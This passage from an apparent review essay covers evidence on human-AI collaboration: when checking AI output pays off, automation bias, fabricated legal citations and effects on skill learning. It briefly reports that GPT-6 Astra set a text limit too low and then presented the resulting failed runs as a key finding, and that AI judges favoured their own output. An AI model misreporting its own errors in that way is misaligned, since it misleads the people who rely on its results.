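Few of these studies can have used generative AI, since the search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT and only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from content-creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the few experiments on performance with generative AI tend not to report how the AI does alone. The −0.23 effect therefore applies fairly directly to asking a chatbot for a verdict, but only loosely to asking it for a draft.

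### Knowing when to overrule the AI

Whether the person or the AI was stronger mattered even more than the type of task. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and co-authors, in which the set-up and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks.

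| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | If people always trusted the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the person and the AI make mistakes independently. With birds, both are wrong in about 5% of cases (0.19 × 0.27), so someone who always knew which answer to trust would be right 95% of the time. People came within five points of this limit with birds but fell 19 points short of the limit for hotel reviews.

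Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Participants who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI, and on balance, overruling it made the results less accurate.

However, people who are better than the AI at a task do not always improve with its help. The BCG consultants were better than GPT-4 at choosing which clothing brand to invest in, yet they chose worse with its help than without it. GPT-4 gave them a persuasive argument along with its answer, which may be harder to dismiss than a bare label on a picture.

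If the general pattern holds, people who make the final decision will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI becomes more accurate than they are. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. But in radiology or bail decisions, rare mistakes can be so harmful that it is worth having a person who prevents a few of them, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

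### Finding out who was right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the average is so poor partly because people in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment gave them about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

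Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same 370 effect sizes according to whether people received feedback and whether the AI explained its answers.

| g, compared with the better partner | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

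Explanations without feedback came with a clear loss. An explanation gives people a reason to accept an answer, and without feedback they cannot learn whether such reasons are usually good. Pairs that had both explanations and feedback tended to beat the better partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no difference on average, and this split suggests that two opposite effects cancelled out in that average.

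The evidence for the positive effect is limited. Only 24 effect sizes come from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that provided it may differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to learn. The direction of the effects stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. Because their results are correlational, they call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

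Three studies made it possible to track learning from case to case. In these, people came to agree more with a better-performing AI when the task gave them useful clues, but not when it gave them none.

Many knowledge workers don't find out quickly whether an AI answer was right. A support worker sees within minutes whether a suggested reply has helped the customer, but an analyst may wait a year to learn whether a recommendation was sound. Workers without quick feedback can thoroughly check a sample of AI answers and record how many were wrong and what the wrong ones looked like. The error rate helps them decide how carefully to check other answers on that kind of task.

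### When a check is worth the time

A check takes time on every piece of AI work but pays off only on the faulty ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

- R is the time the check takes.
- q is the chance that the AI's output is sound.
- d is the chance that the check catches a fault if there is one.
- H is the time it takes a person to do the work again by hand.
- L is the cost of a fault that nobody catches, converted into working time.

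Call the time spent on prompting P. Someone who doesn't check the output spends P and, with probability 1 − q, also pays L:

cost without a check = P + (1 − q) × L

Someone who checks spends P + R. If the output is faulty, the check catches the fault with probability d, and the person redoes the work. Otherwise the fault slips through:

cost with a check = P + R + (1 − q) × [d × H + (1 − d) × L]

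Subtracting the cost with a check from the cost without one leaves (1 − q) × d × (L − H) − R. The check therefore pays when

R < (1 − q) × d × (L − H)

The right-hand side is the chance that the check finds a fault, multiplied by what finding it saves.

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. With AI, it takes 5 minutes of prompting, and nine reports in ten are sound. A check takes 15 minutes and catches 60% of faults, and a missed fault wastes 600 minutes. The right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.6 × 540 = 32.4 minutes, so the 15-minute check is worth doing. The first row of the table gives the expected time for each way of working, and the other rows use different values for the AI's reliability and the time wasted by a missed fault.

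| Chance the output is sound | Cost of a missed fault | Person alone | AI with a check | AI without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 minutes | 60 | 47.6 | 65 |
| 99% | 600 minutes | 60 | 22.8 | 11 |
| 99% | 6,000 minutes | 60 | 44.4 | 65 |
| 90% | 6,000 minutes | 60 | 263.6 | 605 |

In the first row, AI saves time only because someone checks its work. Without the check, the person would do better to write the report themselves. When the output is 99% reliable, checking is no longer worthwhile, but it becomes worthwhile again if a missed fault does ten times as much harm. So even as AI becomes more reliable, its work will still need checking if people respond by giving it more important tasks.

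The formula is limited because it only compares checking with not checking. In the last row, a check saves more than 340 minutes, but writing the report by hand still takes far less time overall. The check would have to catch about 94% of faults for AI to be the better choice.

These figures assume that the check raises no false alarms and that people make no mistakes. Relaxing the two assumptions shifts the comparison in opposite directions. If the check wrongly rejects one sound report in ten, and the person then rewrites that report, the first-row figure rises from 47.6 to 53 minutes. If one handwritten report in fifty contained a fault that added 600 minutes, working alone would take an average of 72 minutes, not 60.

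Checks are also easy to neglect because the person who does them may not be the one who benefits. Suppose that colleagues lose most of the time wasted by a missed fault, as they do with workslop, and the writer loses only 100 of the 600 minutes. The check then saves the writer 0.1 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes, so the writer saves time by skipping it. Each time the writer does so, the organisation loses an average of 17.4 minutes.

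### Review the work and redo it if necessary

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) consider the same kind of trade-off for a much wider range of work. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The best models of the time were approaching these experts in the quality of their work, so the paper also analyses whether AI with human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than experts working unaided.

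In the simplest case, an expert reviews the AI's output and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is P + R + (1 − q) × H, where P is prompting time, R is review time, q is the probability that the output is acceptable, and H is the time the job takes by hand. AI saves time on average when P + R is less than q × H. For a report that takes 60 minutes by hand, with 5 minutes of prompting and 15 of review, this means more than a third of the AI's reports must be acceptable. If half of them are, the expected time is 50 minutes.

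This test is much easier to pass than the one in the table because it assumes that the reviewer catches every fault, so it leaves out the time lost to missed ones. If the reviewer catches only 60% of faults and each missed fault adds 600 minutes, the expected time at 50% reliability is 158 minutes, not 50. Review and redo is a fair estimate for work that visibly fails, such as a program that won't run, but it is too optimistic for a fluent report that contains a wrong figure.

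### AI output against an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on work its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November test met those standards on any task.

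The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, but a high place on that index did not mean a high q. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, though, the models recycled existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples from an earlier round in October, which covered 11 tasks according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 put so much information into it that the point was lost. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text they could use too low, so 22% of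 the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Even a careful reader of the finished write-up could easily miss the GPT-6 Astra error, so a check of the prose would have a low d for it. The number of failed runs was correct, but only someone who looked at the settings would discover that it didn't reflect the models' abilities.

The leading models in October met an average of 65% of the grading criteria, but Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if an employee had submitted it. In the calculation, q was therefore close to zero. The AI could still save time if the faults were quick to repair. For the 60-minute report, with 5 minutes of prompting and 15 of checking, repairs would have to take less than 40 minutes and the check would have to find every fault.

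The gain grows once most outputs are acceptable on the first try. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch's staff chose the tasks and set the standard, so the scores apply to work like theirs. An employer less strict about style might accept more of the output.

### Letting another AI do the checking

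If a second AI could check the work, R would fall to almost nothing. The evidence so far suggests that such a check is useful but incomplete. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agrees with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. Still, OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

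An AI judge also tends to miss faults that are difficult to check for. The Center for AI Safety describes a 3D image by GPT-5.5 that could be exposed as a fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. A judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. Hong found another weakness in the November test, where models preferred their own output to better work by people.

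The formula shows how an AI check would affect the need for a human one. Suppose that an AI check of the 60-minute report takes one minute and catches 40% of faults. At 90% reliability it is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 540 = 21.6 minutes, far more than the minute it takes. About 6% of the reports that pass it are still faulty. A human check that catches 60% of those faults is worth about 20 minutes, so it is still worthwhile if it takes 15 minutes.

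The remaining faults are probably harder to find, though, because the AI has already caught the easy ones. If the person catches only 40% of them, the human check saves about 13.5 minutes, which is less time than it takes. To make the check worthwhile, the person needs to check what the AI cannot, for instance by opening the original sources or asking someone who knows the client.

### Skill at questioning and verifying output

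The chance of catching a fault also depends on who is checking. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* examines "AI interaction competence", the skill of writing precise prompts, filtering and verifying the answers, and refining the result over several rounds. The experiment began with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, who had three days to teach themselves how large language models work.

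A randomly chosen group of students could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. Everyone was supposed to study at least three hours a day. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the others 48%. The gains from ChatGPT went mainly to skilled users, and skill mattered most for students who started with little knowledge of the subject.

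It is hard to know how much weight this deserves. Twenty students in the group without ChatGPT dropped out before the exam, compared with nine in the other group, which could bias the exam scores in either direction depending on who left. The researchers also describe their measure of the skill inconsistently, first as a self-rating in a survey and later as something they inferred from students' behaviour. If students rated themselves, the measure may partly reflect confidence or experience with chatbots.

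The measure also combines prompting with verification, so the result does not show which of them helped. The exam tested what students had learned, not whether they could find faults in finished work. The experiment still makes it plausible that verification skill matters.

Some beginners in the ChatGPT group received a list of topics to study and a recommended order. They scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for beginners without the list, and their scores varied less. The difference could be due to chance, but the list seemed to help the least skilled most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. This suggests that employers may partly make up for a lack of skill with a fixed procedure, such as a list of what to verify and in which order, but may achieve little by telling people to spend longer.

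Enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to skill in using it. Students who preferred to learn with a chatbot were somewhat better at using one, but the correlation was only 0.26. If a manager lets volunteers decide how a team uses AI, some of them will therefore be more enthusiastic than skilled.

### Drafting or commenting

Vaccaro and colleagues think human-AI pairs would do better if each partner did only the parts of a task it does best. Only three of their 106 experiments divided the work in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative.

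In writing, the AI most often drafts and the person checks, which makes the AI a ghostwriter. Alternatively, the person writes and the AI comments as a critic. The review *AI and jobs* favours using the AI as a critic, which tends to help less skilled writers without making experts worse.

A likely reason is that an AI's mistakes are easier to catch when it comments on a text than when it writes one. Experts know what their own text was supposed to say, so they can dismiss a bad comment in seconds. When they read an AI draft, they have to find the mistakes in unfamiliar sentences, and any they miss stay in the text.

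The same calculation shows when each division is better. Suppose 2% of the person's own reports contain a serious fault. The person spends five minutes reading the AI's comments, finds half of these faults as a result, and takes ten minutes to repair each one. The AI's drafts are sound 90% of the time, and the person checks them as before. The table gives the expected minutes for each division.

| | Missed fault costs 600 minutes | Missed fault costs 6,000 minutes |
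|---|---|---|
| Person writes alone | 72 | 180 |
| Person writes, AI comments | 71 | 125 |
| AI drafts, person checks | 48 | 271 |

The AI should draft when mistakes have fairly minor consequences, because the hour of writing it saves outweighs the extra mistakes. In that case, comments are barely worth the time it takes to read them. If mistakes have serious consequences, the person should write, and five minutes spent on comments saves almost an hour on average.

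The figures are invented, and changing them can change the ranking. If 99% of the AI's drafts were sound, having it draft would take about 45 minutes, even if each fault took a lot of time to deal with, and would be the best choice again. The calculation also leaves out some differences between the two divisions of work. A person who writes the text has to work out what they think, and can answer questions about it afterwards.

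## What happens when people rely on AI without checking

People who accept AI output without checking it run two risks. Errors can pass into finished work, such as a court filing or a client report, and people may gradually lose the skill that the AI replaced or fail to learn it at all. Either can happen without the other. For example, a skilled lawyer can cite a precedent that a chatbot invented, and a trainee can submit correct AI-written code without learning how to write it.

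### Overreliance and automation bias

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) defines overreliance as any human decision that follows a model's wrong answer, even if the person checked carefully and missed the error. For deciding how to work, it is more useful to limit the term to accepting errors that a proper check would have exposed, because no check catches everything.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. The idea is older than generative AI and comes from research on aircraft cockpits and other automated systems. People with this bias may follow wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. A lawyer who cites a precedent the chatbot invented makes an error of commission. If the chatbot leaves out the most important ruling for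 the other side and the lawyer doesn't notice, that is an error of omission. Checking the citations won't reveal the omission, because it adds nothing false to the text.

Experience does not reliably protect people from misleading AI advice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews a study by Jussupow and co-authors in which doctors, both beginners and experienced radiologists, misdiagnosed more cases when the AI misled them than when they had no advice. In another study, physicians thought more critically when the system disagreed with them than when it agreed, so a doctor is least likely to reconsider a wrong first impression when the AI shares it. A good tool can also make people less careful. In a study by Dell'Acqua, recruiters who received a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

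### Invented precedents in court

Lawyers cite earlier rulings to support their arguments, and a chatbot can produce a convincing ruling that no court made. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier it held 712, about 90% of them written in 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

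The problem may now be shrinking. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, but part of it is probably due to delays in finding cases. If those 1,390 cases are part of the 2,334 total, about 940 date from earlier years. The database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older decisions since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

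Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the public database on 12 October. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. About a fifth of the entries involving lawyers listed a professional sanction, and about a quarter listed a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Many entries list only a warning.

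Courts punish evasion more than the original mistake. In the case with the largest sum, lawyers in Oregon deleted the fake rulings from their filing but kept the legal claims that the rulings supposedly backed. The court called this a cover-up. A federal appeals court that imposed a $2,500 penalty wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. A New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered the fakes, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

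Sometimes the judge or arbitrator misses the error too. In April 2026 a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The following month Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where, according to Charlotin's database, both a prosecutor and a judge had used AI.

Lawyers cannot avoid the problem by switching to specialised software. A 2025 article by Magesh and co-authors, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. Vaquill found only 117 entries for American lawyers that named the tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers.

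### Why the cases give no error rate

Nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that were sound, so the share that were faulty is unknown. If the 2,334 cases came from 20,000 AI-assisted filings, about 12% were faulty, but if they came from 20 million, about 0.01% were. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered, and he may be right, but the database is not enough to tell. The rapid growth in 2025 also does not show that lawyers became more careless, because more of them may have started using AI.

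A filing enters the database only if someone notices the error, the court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Countries are hard to compare because Charlotin's coverage is strong for the United States, where court records are easier to get. A separate British list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

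The database also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes that a ruling doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real ruling to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Charlotin does record misquoted and misrepresented rulings, but courts probably miss more of these than invented ones. If new models produce fewer invented rulings but still misrepresent real ones, the number of recorded cases could fall faster than the number of errors.

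The cases are still good evidence that professionals skip checks they could easily make. These lawyers were responsible for what they signed and could lose money or the right to practise, yet they did not look up each citation, which would have caught every invented ruling.

### Consulting reports with invented sources

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte Australia report, produced for about A$440,000, on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Fortune (2025) describes these errors as allegedly AI-generated. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed them and alerted the media. The department told Deloitte the allegations were serious and asked for a response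 by the end of the day.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the fee, according to CFO Dive. The department put a corrected version on its website in early October, when the original had been public for more than two months. An outside reader who knew the subject found the errors, which both Deloitte and the department had missed.

Another large consulting firm, KPMG, was similarly embarrassed in June 2026, when its report about AI turned out to contain many AI hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI*). Academic authors make the same mistake. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found a sharp rise in references to papers that do not exist.

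As with the court filings, the total number of reports needed to calculate an error rate is missing. Most consulting reports go to private clients, and no outside expert reads them. A client who found a fake source might ask for a discount and not report it publicly. The two published cases therefore can't show whether such errors are rare in consulting or just rarely become public.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

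People may skip checks partly because they trust the tool. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of how they had used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI tended to report less critical thinking about its output, while those more confident in their own skills tended to report more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

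Respondents had to judge their own thinking, which is harder than estimating how long a task took, and the developers in METR's study got even their working time badly wrong. An expert may spot an error in a paragraph so quickly that it hardly feels like thinking, while a beginner may report a lot of critical thinking about the same paragraph and still miss the error.

The survey also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People who dislike checking may prefer to believe that the tool is reliable. Some of the confidence may also be justified, because checking isn't always worth the time when the output is usually sound or mistakes do little harm. To identify overreliance, the researchers would have had to know which of the 936 outputs were wrong. Experiments can provide that information. Yao cites experiments by Shaw and Nave in which participants barely questioned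 the AI's suggestions and said they felt more sure of themselves even when it had been wrong.

404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”* claims more than the survey found. Its headline comes from a passage in which Lee and colleagues discuss the "irony of automation", an idea from the 1980s. When a machine takes over the routine cases and leaves people the difficult exceptions, people lose the practice that the routine cases gave them. This could plausibly happen, but the survey did not test anyone's abilities, so it did not find that they had declined.

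### Better work without lasting knowledge

Researchers have to take a tool away to find out whether people have learned from it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues did this in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, with BCG consultants who attempted work the firm would normally give to data scientists. The study used coding, statistics and prediction problems, chosen so that ChatGPT could help with them but not solve them by itself. Randomly chosen consultants got ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in it. The others got 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar resources. Each consultant attempted two of the three 90-minute tasks.

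Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. The ChatGPT users who already knew some coding did as well as professional data scientists on coding and statistics. When everyone later answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, the two groups did about equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

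The consultants who used ChatGPT did far better work than the others and, as far as the test could measure, learned about as much, so the results don't show that ChatGPT harmed their skills. That is a good result for a one-off project. But a manager who saw the finished code could easily overestimate what a consultant could do, or check, without help. The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve, so using it had not taught them when to distrust it.

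The paper describes a trial involving 986 consultants, but its abstract gives a sample of 573, and only 487 submitted any work on the tasks. If access to ChatGPT kept some weaker consultants in the trial, the comparison would understate ChatGPT's benefit and perhaps also how much its users learned.

### Learning a new programming tool

Shen and Tamkin found that developers who had access to an AI assistant while using an unfamiliar tool did worse on a quiz afterward. They recruited 52 developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using a brief introduction with examples. A random half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took the quiz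 without AI.

The developers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, which is a large effect. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group was not significantly faster on average. But four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time, while everyone with AI finished, so the 35-minute limit made the time saved by AI look smaller than it was.

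The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which was frustrating but useful practice. People need the same skill to check AI-written code, so someone who learns a tool by letting AI write everything may become less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

The experiment was small and covered about an hour. Developers often learn a library over weeks, and when a program first fails, they might pick up what they missed. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents that write code without a conversation, but they expect the loss to be greater with such agents, because users do not even need to formulate questions.

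### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two and answered reading comprehension questions in the third. A randomly chosen group had a chatbot preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

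| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the difference. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test that everyone took first without AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

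It is unclear what this gap measures. The group without AI had just warmed up by solving a series of fraction problems by hand, while the others had mostly copied answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, but lack of practice alone would produce much the same difference in the number of problems solved. Participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than people at work usually do.

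Cheating could also distort the results. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside AI, but in two pilot runs of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, between a quarter and a third of the developers in the group without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platwhere they could record screens. If people in Liu and colleagues' control group cheated more often than those who had just lost their chatbot, the measured gap between the groups would be too large.

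Liu and colleagues found that a few minutes of copying can leave people slightly worse prepared for the next problem than people who worked through the earlier ones. They tested people immediately and make no claim about the next day. It is unknown whether years of daily use have a larger effect.

### The essay study that recorded brain activity

A 2025 study by Kosmyna and co-authors, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, became far better known than any of these experiments. Participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tool while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many in it struggled to quote from the essay they had just written. The researchers called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

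Only 54 people took part, and 18 returned for the last session, in which they switched between writing with ChatGPT and writing without a tool. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. Critics have also objected to how the team analysed and reported the brain recordings.

Someone who asks ChatGPT for an essay does less of the writing, so lower brain activity during the task is unsurprising. Even a larger study with the same result would not show damage. The important question is how well people write later without ChatGPT, and 18 people are too few to answer it.

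### Apprentices who learned just as much

In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools, a much larger sample than Shen and Tamkin's. Each school randomly gave some apprentices a ChatGPT Pro account and left the others without internet access, as in their official exams. After a baseline task, everyone attempted one task from the curriculum and two beyond it that required the skills of a junior software or network engineer.

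The apprentices with ChatGPT scored roughly twice as high as the others, a gain of 26 to 44 percentage points. On the two tasks beyond their training, the gain was 26 to 31 points. Part of it came from apprentices who would otherwise have handed in nothing. The apprentices with ChatGPT also reported less frustration and more enjoyment.

After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT did no worse, and on several tasks they did better. Similarly, in the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, people who had used an assistant understood the business problem as well as those who had not. The support workers also stayed faster when their assistant went down.

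The design may explain part of the contrast with Shen and Tamkin. Apprentices facing an unfamiliar task without internet access couldn't look up what they were missing, and many gave up. ChatGPT's answer may have been the only teaching material available. Shen and Tamkin's developers had an introduction with examples, and 22 of the 26 without AI finished both programs, so they were able to learn from the struggle. People learn from difficulty when they can get through it with some effort, but when they can't, a worked solution may teach them more.

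The study also compared ChatGPT with no outside help, while most people at work could search the web or ask a colleague. Like Liu and colleagues, Brosch and colleagues tested people only minutes later. The apprentices' result is strong evidence that using AI doesn't have to reduce understanding in the short term, but it can't show whether an apprentice could do the same task alone a month later.

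### Skills that people already had

Most experiments involve people who are learning something new. Evidence about established skills is scarcer and mixed. The most worrying result comes from a study by Budzyń and co-authors of doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before.

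That is a fall of about a fifth, in a task where a missed growth can be fatal. But the study was observational, so other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could have contributed. The AI in the study marks suspicious areas on a video image, which is quite unlike a chatbot that drafts text.

Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports a randomised experiment with practising patent attorneys that lasted three months, which is unusually long for this subject. Routine use of AI improved the quality of their work. When the attorneys then did a task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it showed better judgement than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them scored very well and more scored badly.

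Senior lawyers may have learned more because they could judge the AI's drafts. Someone who has written hundreds of patent applications can compare an unexpected phrase with their own habits and keep it if it is better. A junior lawyer has less to compare it with. This would fit the wide spread among junior lawyers if some questioned the drafts and others accepted them. Google sells AI tools, so it has an interest in the result, although it also published the less favorable finding about junior staff.

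In chess, which has a longer record, players who trained with computers gained roughly 11 points a year in Elo rating, a measure of skill relative to other players, according to a study by Gaessler and Piezunka that Yao cites. But a chess computer mostly replaces the opponent, and the player still has to find the moves. Tournaments also ban computers, so players can't mistake the computer's strength for their own.

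### Answers, hints and explanations

The clearest evidence on how to use AI without losing the skill comes from a randomized experiment in high school mathematics. Bastani and co-authors had some students practise with an ordinary ChatGPT interface, some with an AI tutor that gave hints, and some without AI. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% higher grades during practice but 17% lower grades on a later exam taken without it. Students with the tutor also got higher grades during practice, and they did no worse on the exam.

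The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study chose how to work. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers who had AI into six groups.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
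| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The developers who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, but they scored 26 points higher. Those who kept asking the AI to fix errors took the longest and scored the lowest.

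The groups are tiny, and the table provides little evidence about whether AI can improve learning. The average score across all 24 developers works out at about 51%. Adding the gap that Shen and Tamkin report gives an average of about two-thirds for the developers without AI. The people who used the assistant to understand the code therefore mostly scored about the same as those without AI. The only much higher score is the average of two people.

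The developers who asked for explanations may also have been more motivated. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows that such comparisons can mislead. Among participants who had the chatbot, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems, those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and those who never used it solved 89%. Those who never used it had practised in the same way as the control group, who solved 77%. The 12-point difference must therefore come from chance or from differences between people who choose to use a chatbot and people who don't, even though all the groups had scored about equally well on the test at the start. The same is probably true of part of the gap between participants who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

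Researchers have only indirect evidence about longer-term effects. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs after ChatGPT's release progressed slightly more slowly, with about 6% less than the average gain in rating. Yao found no clear loss among people who had also qualified for international contests that ban AI.

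Yao's explanation is that these contestants used AI to support their practice, while the others used it to avoid practising. The first group may also have been more talented or determined. The trace is uncertain, because someone who chooses easier problems would also solve more of them on the first attempt.

The experiments agree more on what to avoid. People learned least when the AI gave them an answer they could have worked out and they did not then try to understand it. Delegating a task does little harm if the person never needs to do it alone. If someone needs a skill to catch the AI's mistakes, it is safer to attempt the work first or ask for a hint, and to question any answer before using it.

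Finished work doesn't show whether people could do it without AI, because AI makes everyone's output look competent. An MIT committee suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments if the course's main assessment forbids it. At work, people can test their own skills by occasionally doing a task without AI, preferably one where a mistake would do no harm.

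## How AI has changed the number and quality of academic papers

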